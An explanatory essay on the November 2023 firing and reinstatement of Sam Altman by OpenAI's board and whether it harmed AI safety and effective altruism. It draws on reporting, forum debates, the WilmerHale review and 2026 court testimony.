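# Did the OpenAI board's November 2023 ouster of Sam Altman set back AI safety?

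## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the charity that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had the job back, and three of the four were leaving the board. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. People who care about it have argued ever since over whether the firing, usually called the ouster, set their cause back.

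The ouster could have set back AI safety in several ways. Politicians, investors and the public may have come to take AI safety less seriously, along with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time and that funds much AI safety work. People at OpenAI who put safety first may have lost influence by giving up board seats, jobs and the power to block decisions. The ouster may also have led people, at OpenAI or elsewhere, to make worse decisions about dangerous AI than they would have made if the board had not fired Altman. Any of these setbacks could happen without the others. For example, journalists could mock EA for months without any company changing how it tests its models, and directors could lose their seats in an affair that made regulators more watchful.

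### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and other Silicon Valley investors and entrepreneurs founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a program that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, for the benefit of everyone. The founders pledged $1 billion. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, OpenAI claims that only about $130 million arrived, and large models needed far more computing power than that could buy. So in 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" company in which first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above the cap.

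The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Investors and employees all signed agreements that opened with a prominent notice that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The company's operating agreement, as quoted by the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain, also ranked the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The Charter declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) thought such language may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when they fired Altman, because they also owed the ordinary duties of nonprofit directors.

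Investors had no seats on OpenAI's board, and Microsoft, which had put in more than $10 billion, had no vote on who ran the company. The directors also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, a majority of directors could add or remove board members by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning. The same majority could dismiss the chief executive.

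Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, written during the crisis, pointed out that Microsoft had practical power over OpenAI whatever the contracts said, because OpenAI could not keep training larger models without raising more money.

### Six directors, four votes

Three directors left the board during 2023: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Nobody replaced them. If they had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and four votes would have been one short of a majority. The remaining directors had been quarrelling for more than a year, partly over who should fill vacancies, according to New York Times reporting that the programmer Willison highlighted at the time in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*.

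That left Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, with four others.

- **Ilya Sutskever**, a co-founder and the chief scientist, co-led the superalignment team, which OpenAI had formed that July to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. He expected AGI soon and feared it, but he did not come out of the EA movement.
- **Adam D'Angelo**, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, had no known EA ties either.
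- **Helen Toner**, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had worked at Open Philanthropy, the main foundation in the EA world. A $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy had created CSET.
- **Tasha McCauley**, a technology entrepreneur, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that incubates EA nonprofits.

The balance of votes on the board mattered to Sutskever in particular. He testified under oath in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, and a reader later posted part of the testimony as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community's debate takes place. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not planned it because it was not feasible until several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously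 friendly with Sam".

EA's connection with OpenAI predated these events. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI at least $30 million in OpenAI's early years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, had joined the board by 2017. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of the OpenAI staff who left to found a rival, Anthropic, in 2021. He gave up his board seat to avoid the conflict of interest, and Toner replaced him.

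By late 2023, being associated with effective altruism (EA) had become awkward. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a year earlier, and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's most famous adherents, had defrauded customers of billions of dollars. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* described EA's reputation as having "cratered" along with his fortunes. Two days before the ouster, OpenAI's own leaders were discussing their worry that the press would portray them as effective altruists. EA had therefore already lost goodwill when two directors with ties to it voted to fire Altman, the most popular chief executive in the industry, and any estimate of how much the ouster hurt EA has to account for that earlier loss.

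### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023, CSET published a policy paper co-written by Toner on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI credible to one another. One passage compared the launches of ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had held Claude back until another company released something similarly capable. Toner and her co-authors took this as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

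Altman objected in an email, which the New York Times saw and Futurism summarised, that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. Toner told the other directors that she had been writing for academics and wished she had phrased things better. Altman then tried to have her removed from the board, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023).

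Sutskever testified that he found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director, and that at one point he had expressed support for Toner leaving. Had she left, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have made up a majority of the five remaining directors, enough to fill the empty seats. But Sutskever, whose vote Altman would have needed, was turning against him. That same month, Sutskever's responsibilities at the company had shrunk amid friction with Altman and Brockman. He took his complaints to the independent directors and later set them out in long memos.

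### 17 to 22 November

Early on Friday afternoon, San Francisco time, the four directors dismissed Altman over a video call. They had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, the night before. Microsoft got one minute's notice, according to *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, a compilation that the blogger Zvi published on the Monday. OpenAI (2023) publicly announced that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though he was supposed to remain an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

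At a staff meeting after the firing, Sutskever said he could see why people called it a coup, but he disagreed. In his view, the board had been doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

On Saturday, the explanations became vaguer. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. Investors and executives pressed for Altman's return and set the directors a five o'clock deadline to resign, then another on Sunday. According to press reports, the board agreed in principle but then could not settle who would replace it or whether it must publicly clear Altman of wrongdoing.

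At one meeting after the firing, the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and said this could not be consistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it could be. He thought she could be right in some extreme circumstances, but not in these.

The directors also talked to Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and that he joined a call with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei. The Amodeis were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more open to it, but did not know which side had approached the other. The Marketing AI Institute reported that after the transcript came out,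 Toner used social media to dispute his account of her role. Sutskever confirmed again in court in May 2026 that the talks took place, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

On Sunday, Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge. Murati, still nominally in charge, was working to rehire him and Brockman. That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch who had spoken in favour of slowing AI development. Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that it had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". Within three days of the firing, a senior executive and the board's new chief executive had both told the public that it was not about safety, while Sutskever's talk of the mission had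 led some staff to think it was.

Just before midnight in San Francisco, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. This changed the negotiations because employees who wanted to follow Altman could now move together to Microsoft, which assured all of them positions.

On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter complaining that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations and calling them incapable of overseeing the company. The signatories said they might leave for Microsoft unless the board appointed two new lead independent directors, reinstated Altman and Brockman, and all the current directors resigned. Zvi's early count was 505 names, and the total reached about 745 of 770 employees. Murati signed first. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, also said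 publicly that the board should go, so those calling for resignations included people concerned about AI risk.

The letter, signed by nearly 97 percent of staff, is good evidence that they would not work for this board, but weak evidence about whether Altman had been candid with it. OpenAI had been weeks away from a share sale that valued it at $86 billion, and a collapse would have endangered that sale. The staff also had not seen the substance of the charges against Altman.

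Sutskever was the twelfth person to sign the staff letter. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he posted that morning. At the 2026 trial he said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. In his deposition he said he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". Murati has given a similar reason for her own conduct. At a conference in June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). In her testimony, however, Toner described Murati as waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind.

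Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, as PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) reported. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new initial board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Toner and McCauley, the two directors with EA ties, left the board, as did Sutskever. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an inquiry into the events.

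In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told the staff the remaining terms. Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Taylor and Summers would oversee the inquiry, and on 8 December they chose two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale to carry it out. Altman told the staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

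## The case that the failed firing damaged AI safety

People who think the ouster hurt AI safety say that it damaged the cause's reputation among investors and founders, turned OpenAI's staff against safety advocates, and showed other companies that they could ignore a board like OpenAI's. Many of them blame the directors for causing this damage by handling the firing badly.

### Reputation among investors and founders

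Many people in Silicon Valley blamed EA before anyone outside the board knew why it had acted. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the directors had "torched $80B of value". ("Decel" is short for decelerationist, an insult for people who want AI development to slow down.) Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted the post on the Monday after the firing. He conceded that nobody could be sure how much EA had contributed, but thought the affair would very likely make EA even less popular.

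Khosla, a venture capitalist who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, expanded on the charge in an article for The Information, *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the directors' misapplied "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title, which he thought could give its holder a false sense of understanding business. Fortune (2023) reported that in December he was still complaining of directors "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". Reid Hoffman, who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year, more mildly called the firing "a failure of board governance".

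The failed firing gave anyone setting up or investing in a new company a reason to keep safety advocates off the board. A founder who disliked the advocates' views had been able to call them eccentric, but could now point to a case in which people with those views had gained power over the best-known AI company and nearly destroyed it in five days. Zvi noted that weekend that people in technology and venture capital were predicting that the affair would discredit EA and all concern about AI safety forever. He added that they made such predictions every week, but that there were far more of them this time.

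These remarks are good evidence of what influential people said, but much weaker evidence that any of them changed their minds. Armstrong's sentence begins with "if", and the board's interim chief executive soon denied that the firing was over a disagreement on safety. Khosla had money in OpenAI and wrote that the weekend illustrated a view of bad boards he already held. By December he thought the company was "much better off" than a month before, which does not suggest that the directors had done lasting harm to AI's promise.

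### A wedge between safety advocates and OpenAI's staff

On 22 November, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the user Fermi–Dirac Distribution posted the news of Altman's return and asked for a postmortem from an EA perspective. A commenter whom others addressed as Ryan wrote that the affair had driven a "wedge" between the AI safety community and OpenAI's staff, and to some extent between that community and Silicon Valley.

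Ryan still thought that "we at least were the good guys", because a chief executive should not control the board that oversees him. Another commenter disagreed, writing that the directors might have been good guys as concerned humans but were bad guys as board members. This commenter thought the likely result was hostile publicity for AI safety and more momentum for the less cautious people inside OpenAI. A third pointed out that the directors had lost the support of about 95 percent of the staff, apparently including most of those who identified with AI safety.

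Outside advocates cannot change how OpenAI trains and tests its models unless people inside the company listen to them. An engineer who thinks EA nearly cost her a job and a valuable block of shares has less reason to listen. Some forum users saw signs of this resentment. In March 2024, one wrote that Joshua Achiam did good work at OpenAI and regretted that he seemed to really dislike EA. Another had talked to a couple of OpenAI employees and was convinced that their anger at not getting an explanation was sincere.

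However, some of the division predated the firing, since OpenAI's leaders were already worried about the EA label. It is also unclear whether the staff blamed AI safety for what happened. A commenter on *AI safety advocates should consider providing gentle pushback*, an essay posted on LessWrong during the inquiry into the ouster, argued that they probably did not. The commenter guessed that employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from about 1 to 90 percent, so a fight they saw as safety against speed would have split them, and they did not split. The commenter also cited Shear, who said afterwards that he had seen no significant difference between Altman and the board on how soon dangerous AI would come or how dangerous it would be. If this is right, most employees were angry with four directors who would not explain themselves, and a safety advocate who had nothing to do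 with the firing could still get a hearing.

### A board that fires and then gives way

The essay is the fullest statement of the argument from precedent. Its author wrote that the affair began with Altman trying to purge the board of serious AI safety advocates and ended with him succeeding, while AI safety advocacy was "roundly defamed, humiliated, and shown to be powerless". Advocates had bet tens of millions of dollars, and nearly a decade of ingratiating themselves with OpenAI, on the belief that board seats would give them influence, and the author concluded that "we were wrong". They had also passed up other useful things they could have done, for fear of seeming hostile.

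A board's power to dismiss a chief executive works partly as a threat, because executives who believe the directors could use it will take some care not to provoke them. After November 2023, executives, investors and employees across the industry knew that OpenAI's directors had used this power and then reinstated Altman within five days. The next board to consider dismissing its chief executive would have to expect the same opposition from its staff and investors.

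Writers with no stake in EA reached similar conclusions. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, described a nonprofit "defanged" by extremely rich people who disliked one of its personnel decisions, and called the result a victory for those who want to build technology as fast as possible. It overstated the defeat by saying that OpenAI had to oust its entire board, because D'Angelo stayed and Altman did not at first regain his board seat.

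The LessWrong essay proposed ways for safety advocates to keep going: an open letter about Altman's conduct, a thorough investigation of the allegations against him, more government scrutiny of OpenAI and Microsoft, and awkward private conversations with friends who had signed the staff letter. Some readers doubted that these steps were gentle. One commenter on the EA Forum's copy warned that Altman was a very experienced political player and that "two quite senior EA's just got outplayed". Another replied that the two had lost inside OpenAI, where financial and career incentives worked against them, and that public opinion might be more favourable.

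The precedent did less harm if the board had never had much power to lose, which people on the EA Forum debated at length. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, commented on 2 December 2023 in *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (Salter, 2023) that EA seemed to have tried to "play politics" with Altman. In his account, EA had lent Altman money and credibility in return for a board seat without good grounds for trusting him, had mostly refrained from criticising him, and had then launched a surprise attack. He was unsure whether the lesson was to play politics better, to play less of it, or that EA had been in a weak position and had done as well as anyone could expect.

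The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied the next day that the hand was weak. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, recruited its staff, negotiated its contracts and designed the board that could fire him. He could have found Open Philanthropy's $30 million elsewhere, and nobody noticed when the arrangement that gave the foundation a seat lapsed after three years. Gwern thought Altman had sincerely given the board its power, came to regret it when OpenAI turned out to be worth tens of billions of dollars, and quietly tried to take that power back. The directors were slow to see this because someone who wanted control would be unlikely to set up such a board.

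Wei Dai answered that they could still have asked early on why Altman wanted a board that could restrain him, and requested stronger safeguards while he was willing to grant them. They could also have hired advisers who understood corporate politics, and publicly made their support conditional on staying free to criticise OpenAI. Ryan Carey, another participant, disputed Gwern's history. He said Altman had never knowingly given people worried about AI a near-majority on the board, and that they came close to a majority only because two or three other directors left and Sutskever changed sides.

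If Gwern is right, the firing revealed a weakness that already existed. That discovery would have been painful but useful, because advocates who know that a board seat gives them little control can work on laws or public campaigns instead. Still, the appearance of power has some value, and the directors lost it when the firing failed.

### How the directors handled it

Even people who sympathised with the directors' aims criticised their methods. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised the WilmerHale review, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry, or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. OpenAI's new board declared its full confidence in Altman at the same time, so the summary's judgements warrant some caution. But the main facts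 are not seriously disputed. The directors gave Microsoft one minute's notice and explained the firing to the public only with a single vague phrase.

The directors also misjudged whom they could count on, including Murati and the staff. Altman went home and set up what the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz called a "sort of government-in-exile", in a passage Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman maintains that he was ready to accept his dismissal until others fought back, but Zvi thinks Farrow and Marantz's reporting gives a different picture. On either account, the directors should have prepared for a fight.

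In November 2023 Zvi offered the best-known defence of the decision to fire Altman outright. He argued that a board like OpenAI's had little real power beyond hiring and firing the chief executive and choosing its own members. It could not run the company from day to day, and a chief executive who knows this can arrange matters so that his dismissal would be ruinous. Zvi concluded that the board's only option was to fire Altman while Sutskever was willing to vote for it, because otherwise Altman would sooner or later take control of the board. Gwern's reasoning, which Willison quoted at the time, explains why the board hurried. If Altman had managed to remove Toner, he could have filled the board with friendly directors for good.

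Commenters on Zvi's post doubted that the choice was so stark. They asked why the board could not have removed Altman as a director but kept him as chief executive, or filled the empty seats with sympathetic people. One thought the four directors who fired him should have called a meeting of all six, announced their intention and let Altman argue against it before they voted. Defenders of the firing replied that Altman could still have worked to take over the board without a seat on it, and that if the directors had packed the board, he would have known he had lost their confidence and still been able to retaliate. The four may have feared that Altman would change one of their minds at a meeting.

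The suggestion that the board should have filled its empty seats is the hardest to dismiss. The four votes that removed Altman could have added directors instead. Zvi counted choosing directors among the board's powers, so it had at least two options. New members with experience of running large companies would have made the majority less dependent on Sutskever, who changed sides within three days, and might have insisted on a better plan. But the four would have had to find such people quickly and secretly, and a bigger board would have faced the same staff and the same offer from Microsoft. The underlying problem, as one commenter pointed out, is that a chief executive who can destroy the organisation by leaving already has control if the director with the deciding vote is unwilling to see it destroyed.

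The "one move" argument explains why the directors fired Altman, but not why they stayed silent. Zvi suggested that they had many small examples of Altman's dishonesty and no single damning one. Readers tend to judge such a list by its weakest item, and publishing it might have created legal trouble. He still thought that the board had reasonable explanations available and had "utterly failed" to communicate. His defence therefore doesn't answer the critics' main complaint. The silence did much of the damage because it let the board's opponents supply the explanation.

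### Disagreement about the lessons

In March 2024 the forum's users still disagreed about whether EA had made a mistake. In the thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* (Howard, 2024), one user asked what had gone wrong with EA's involvement in OpenAI. Another replied that it was not clear anything had, because people had handled a difficult situation as well as they could and nobody knew what would have happened otherwise. A third said the board had hurt its own cause by staying silent, and a fourth called the board's conduct "staggering incompetency".

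Another reply explained why they were talking past one another. Someone who expects today's methods to produce AGI soon will think EA went wrong by helping to build OpenAI at all, since that raised the risk of extinction. Those who doubt this will think EA's mistake was tying itself so closely to AI safety that the failed ouster did "great damage to all of EA", including the parts unrelated to AI. The second complaint is about harm to charities that work on malaria or animal welfare, and that harm could be large even if AI safety did not suffer at all.

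Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger in the EA movement, argued in his essay *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* that people should change their minds only a little after any single event. After FTX collapsed, he wrote, everyone told EAs to call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without conclusive proof, to insist on strong boards, and to say nothing in a scandal until a lawyer approved. After the ouster, everyone told them to accuse nobody without conclusive proof, to beware of overly strong boards, and to get their side of the story out at once. He argued that people who change course as far as possible after each disaster will swing from one error to the other.

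One EA Forum user objected that Alexander had caricatured the criticism, and the objection is partly right. The advice about silence, for example, is less contradictory than he makes it look, because a person who may face prosecution has good reason to say nothing, whereas a board that has just publicly accused someone has good reason to explain itself. Alexander's main point still holds, but it concerns what EAs should do next. He accepted that the ouster did damage, calling it the second-biggest disaster the movement had faced.

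### What surveys show about EA's standing

Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the EA movement, has polled Americans about EA since 2022, but none of its published figures isolates the ouster's effect on EA's reputation.

Shortly before the ouster, almost nobody in the United States knew what EA was. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* examined a YouGov poll in which about a fifth of respondents claimed to have heard of it. The estimate fell to 3 percent after checks on whether they really had, and to about 1 percent after stricter checks. The same group's next large survey, *Pulse 2024*, covered 4,890 US adults between July and September 2024 and again found low awareness, at 2 percent or less. Among those who passed the strict test, 51 percent felt positive about EA and 38 percent negative, but those percentages come from roughly a hundred people at most. The Pulse surveys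 also began only after the ouster. Jamie E and Moss (2025) reported the second, which ran from February to April 2025, in *Wave 2 of Pulse*.

Effective altruists' average satisfaction with their movement fell from 6.99 out of 10 at the end of 2022, just after FTX collapsed, to 6.77 in December 2023 and January 2024, after the ouster (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*). More news about FTX, including Bankman-Fried's trial, also came out between the two surveys, so the ouster may account for much of this small drop or none of it.

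Public concern about AI itself is easier to measure, and it has persisted since the ouster. In national polls, more Americans still say they are worried about AI than excited by it.

These polls cannot show that the ouster did no harm, because three years of rapid progress in AI may have raised concern by more than the ouster lowered it. More importantly, the critics worried about the opinions of founders, investors and government officials, and a national sample contains too few of them to measure. A voter can fear AI without having heard of EA or caring who sat on OpenAI's board, but an investor may remember November 2023 very well when deciding whether to accept a board that can fire the chief executive.

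## The case that the firing exposed real problems

When the directors fired Altman, they gave the public no examples of his lack of candour. Toner gave several on 28 May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at OpenAI and in some cases lied outright. If she was right, the directors had a serious reason to act that was unrelated to EA doctrine, and people who blamed AI safety for the affair had misunderstood it.

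### Toner's account

*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Helen Toner's best-known example of the board not being kept informed: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Altman seemed to accept this in a later interview, but suggested that the release had not looked important enough to take to the board. That is plausible, because GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had been available to developers since March 2022, and OpenAI did not expect the launch to be a big event.

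Zilis, then a director, testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She was not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Altman's own remarks support her on this point. Nobody has shown that the board had a rule requiring Altman to report such launches. Without one, the episode suggests that he gave his board little thought, a lesser fault than deceiving it.

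Toner also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly, that it had always meant this to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. The claim that he hid his ownership from the board rested on Toner's word. Even if he stood to gain nothing, the directors had good reason to want to know, because OpenAI's rules let only directors without a financial stake vote on certain conflicts of interest.

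The accusation that matters most to AI safety had the least evidence behind it in 2024. Toner said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She named no product or date and published no documents.

Toner was more specific about Altman's attempt to remove her, saying that after her CSET paper came out, he "started lying to other board members" to push her out. Newspapers had already reported that he gave directors the false impression that McCauley wanted Toner gone. Their sources were anonymous and could have been Toner and McCauley themselves. Altman said he disagreed very significantly with Toner's recollection of events.

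Toner said that in October 2023 two executives told the directors they could not trust Altman, described "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots to support their complaints. Press reports identified the two as Murati and Sutskever. Both denied through lawyers that they had approached the board about him, and Toner said the executives had since tried to play down what they told her.

Toner made at least one false or overstated claim, that Altman had been fired by Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he used to run. Its co-founder Paul Graham replied that the firm had made Altman choose between running it and running OpenAI, and Altman chose OpenAI. Toner had no first-hand knowledge of that episode, but she was on the board during the events of 2023, so the mistake should lower trust in her second-hand claims more than in her first-hand ones.

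Bret Taylor, the new chairman, answered that he was disappointed Helen Toner kept returning to these issues. He did not contest any of her examples, but pointed out that almost all employees had asked for Altman's return and that an independent review had found the firing was not about safety.

### What the WilmerHale review settled

WilmerHale had finished that review in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors led to the firing, and that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and reasons. It also found that they had expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

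WilmerHale found in its review that the directors acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Both sides can quote these findings, which are compatible because a board with broad discretion can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing he did compels it to. The review did not settle whether dismissing Altman was a good decision.

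As Fortune (2024) noted, OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. The public had no way to check the cause for itself. Two years later, the New Yorker found that the inquiry had produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the inquiry, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a damning finding would have reopened the crisis. But they would now depend on Altman for information themselves, which gave them a reason to find out whether he had lied to their predecessors.

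### The memos and the trial

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people, including Altman. They obtained the Sutskever memos, about seventy pages of internal messages and commentary that Sutskever sent to other directors in autumn 2023. They also drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei made while he worked at OpenAI.

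People in Silicon Valley had speculated for more than two years about what Sutskever knew. In an interview on WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said the two reporters had found no single "smoking gun", only many smaller episodes that added up. Some were trivial, such as colleagues' recollection that Altman had apparently claimed to be a champion ping-pong player and then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. He said the claim was probably a joke. The more serious episodes included allegations that he had misled directors and executives about the safety testing some products required. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that some directors concluded from the memos that Altman could not be trusted with a role that put humanity's future in his hands.

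Such a pattern is stronger evidence if the witnesses reached their views separately, and some did not. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", The Star reported. Altman's rivals have also spread false stories about him. Farrow said that he spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's private life, some of them pushed by Musk's intermediaries, and found no evidence for the most persistent one. But most of Farrow and Marantz's sources had independently complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and the two reporters had shown that they would discard accusations they could not verify.

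Several of the people involved later testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. Toner repeated that the board had learned of ChatGPT from social media, and said she was used to directors not being told things, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She said the board had also heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had written it at the board's request, which may explain how his lawyer could deny that he had approached the directors.

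Murati's testimony did the most to fill the gap in Toner's account. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Her testimony makes Toner's accusation that Altman misled the directors about safety processes more believable, because it describes the same kind of falsehood on the same subject. It does not prove the accusation, because it concerns what he told an executive rather than the board.

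Yet Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Toner said that two executives thought Altman was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI. If Murati was one of them, her testimony conflicts with Toner's account. Toner is still the only source for the phrase "psychological abuse".

Wang's (2026) *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". He called the firing an "incredible betrayal". According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, and Altman replied that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

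Two of the witnesses, Murati and Sutskever, had a reason to criticise Altman because each runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI. But Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, and would lose a great deal if his testimony damaged the company.

On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jury found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations had run out, so its verdict did not settle whether Altman had treated his board properly.

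### Dishonesty and safety

The evidence that Altman gave the board cause to dismiss him has grown a good deal since 2023, but there is still little evidence that the directors did so because they thought OpenAI was being reckless with dangerous AI. Arguments about the ouster often conflate these two claims.

Zvi thinks that if Altman lied to directors to change who sat on the board, they had to fire him, because a board can't oversee a chief executive who chooses its members by deceit. The directors could instead have reprimanded Altman and written stricter rules about what he must report. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the directors meant well and did not find their decision unreasonable, but he thought the problems were not serious enough to justify firing Altman. Toner answers that the board had already spent months trying to improve its procedures, and that the executives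 who complained saw no point in giving Altman more feedback.

By late 2026 the testimony was strong enough that a reasonable board could have dismissed Altman, though it does not show that every reasonable board would have. Murati, who described his deceptions under oath, still wanted him in the job.

People with opposing interests agree that safety was not the direct reason for the firing. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. OpenAI's new leaders had an obvious motive to welcome that finding. But Toner also denied that an advance in the technology had frightened the board, even though saying she had tried to stop something dangerous would have won her sympathy among AI safety advocates. She said the substance of her paper had played no part in the firing either. CBS News reported that in court she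 again emphasized concerns about Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight.

Neither the review nor the directors' testimony attributes the firing to Altman refusing a safety request from the board, such as a request to delay a model or spend more on testing. The ouster is therefore weak evidence about whether a safety-minded board could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Armstrong was also wrong about the motive when he talked of a "decel" coup, however much damage that talk did.

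Still, honesty mattered more at OpenAI than at most companies because its directors were supposed to judge whether the company's work served humanity, and Toner said that Altman was their main source of information about it. If he told them that a model had passed a review it had skipped, they could not weigh the risk. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, addressed an allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that none was needed. Schizer said that if this was true, a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

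### What people learned from the failure

Some people in the AI safety community thought the ouster was useful because it failed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, told Wired that it was probably good to expose the board as powerless. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety work, told Semafor that voluntary governance schemes like OpenAI's are fragile.

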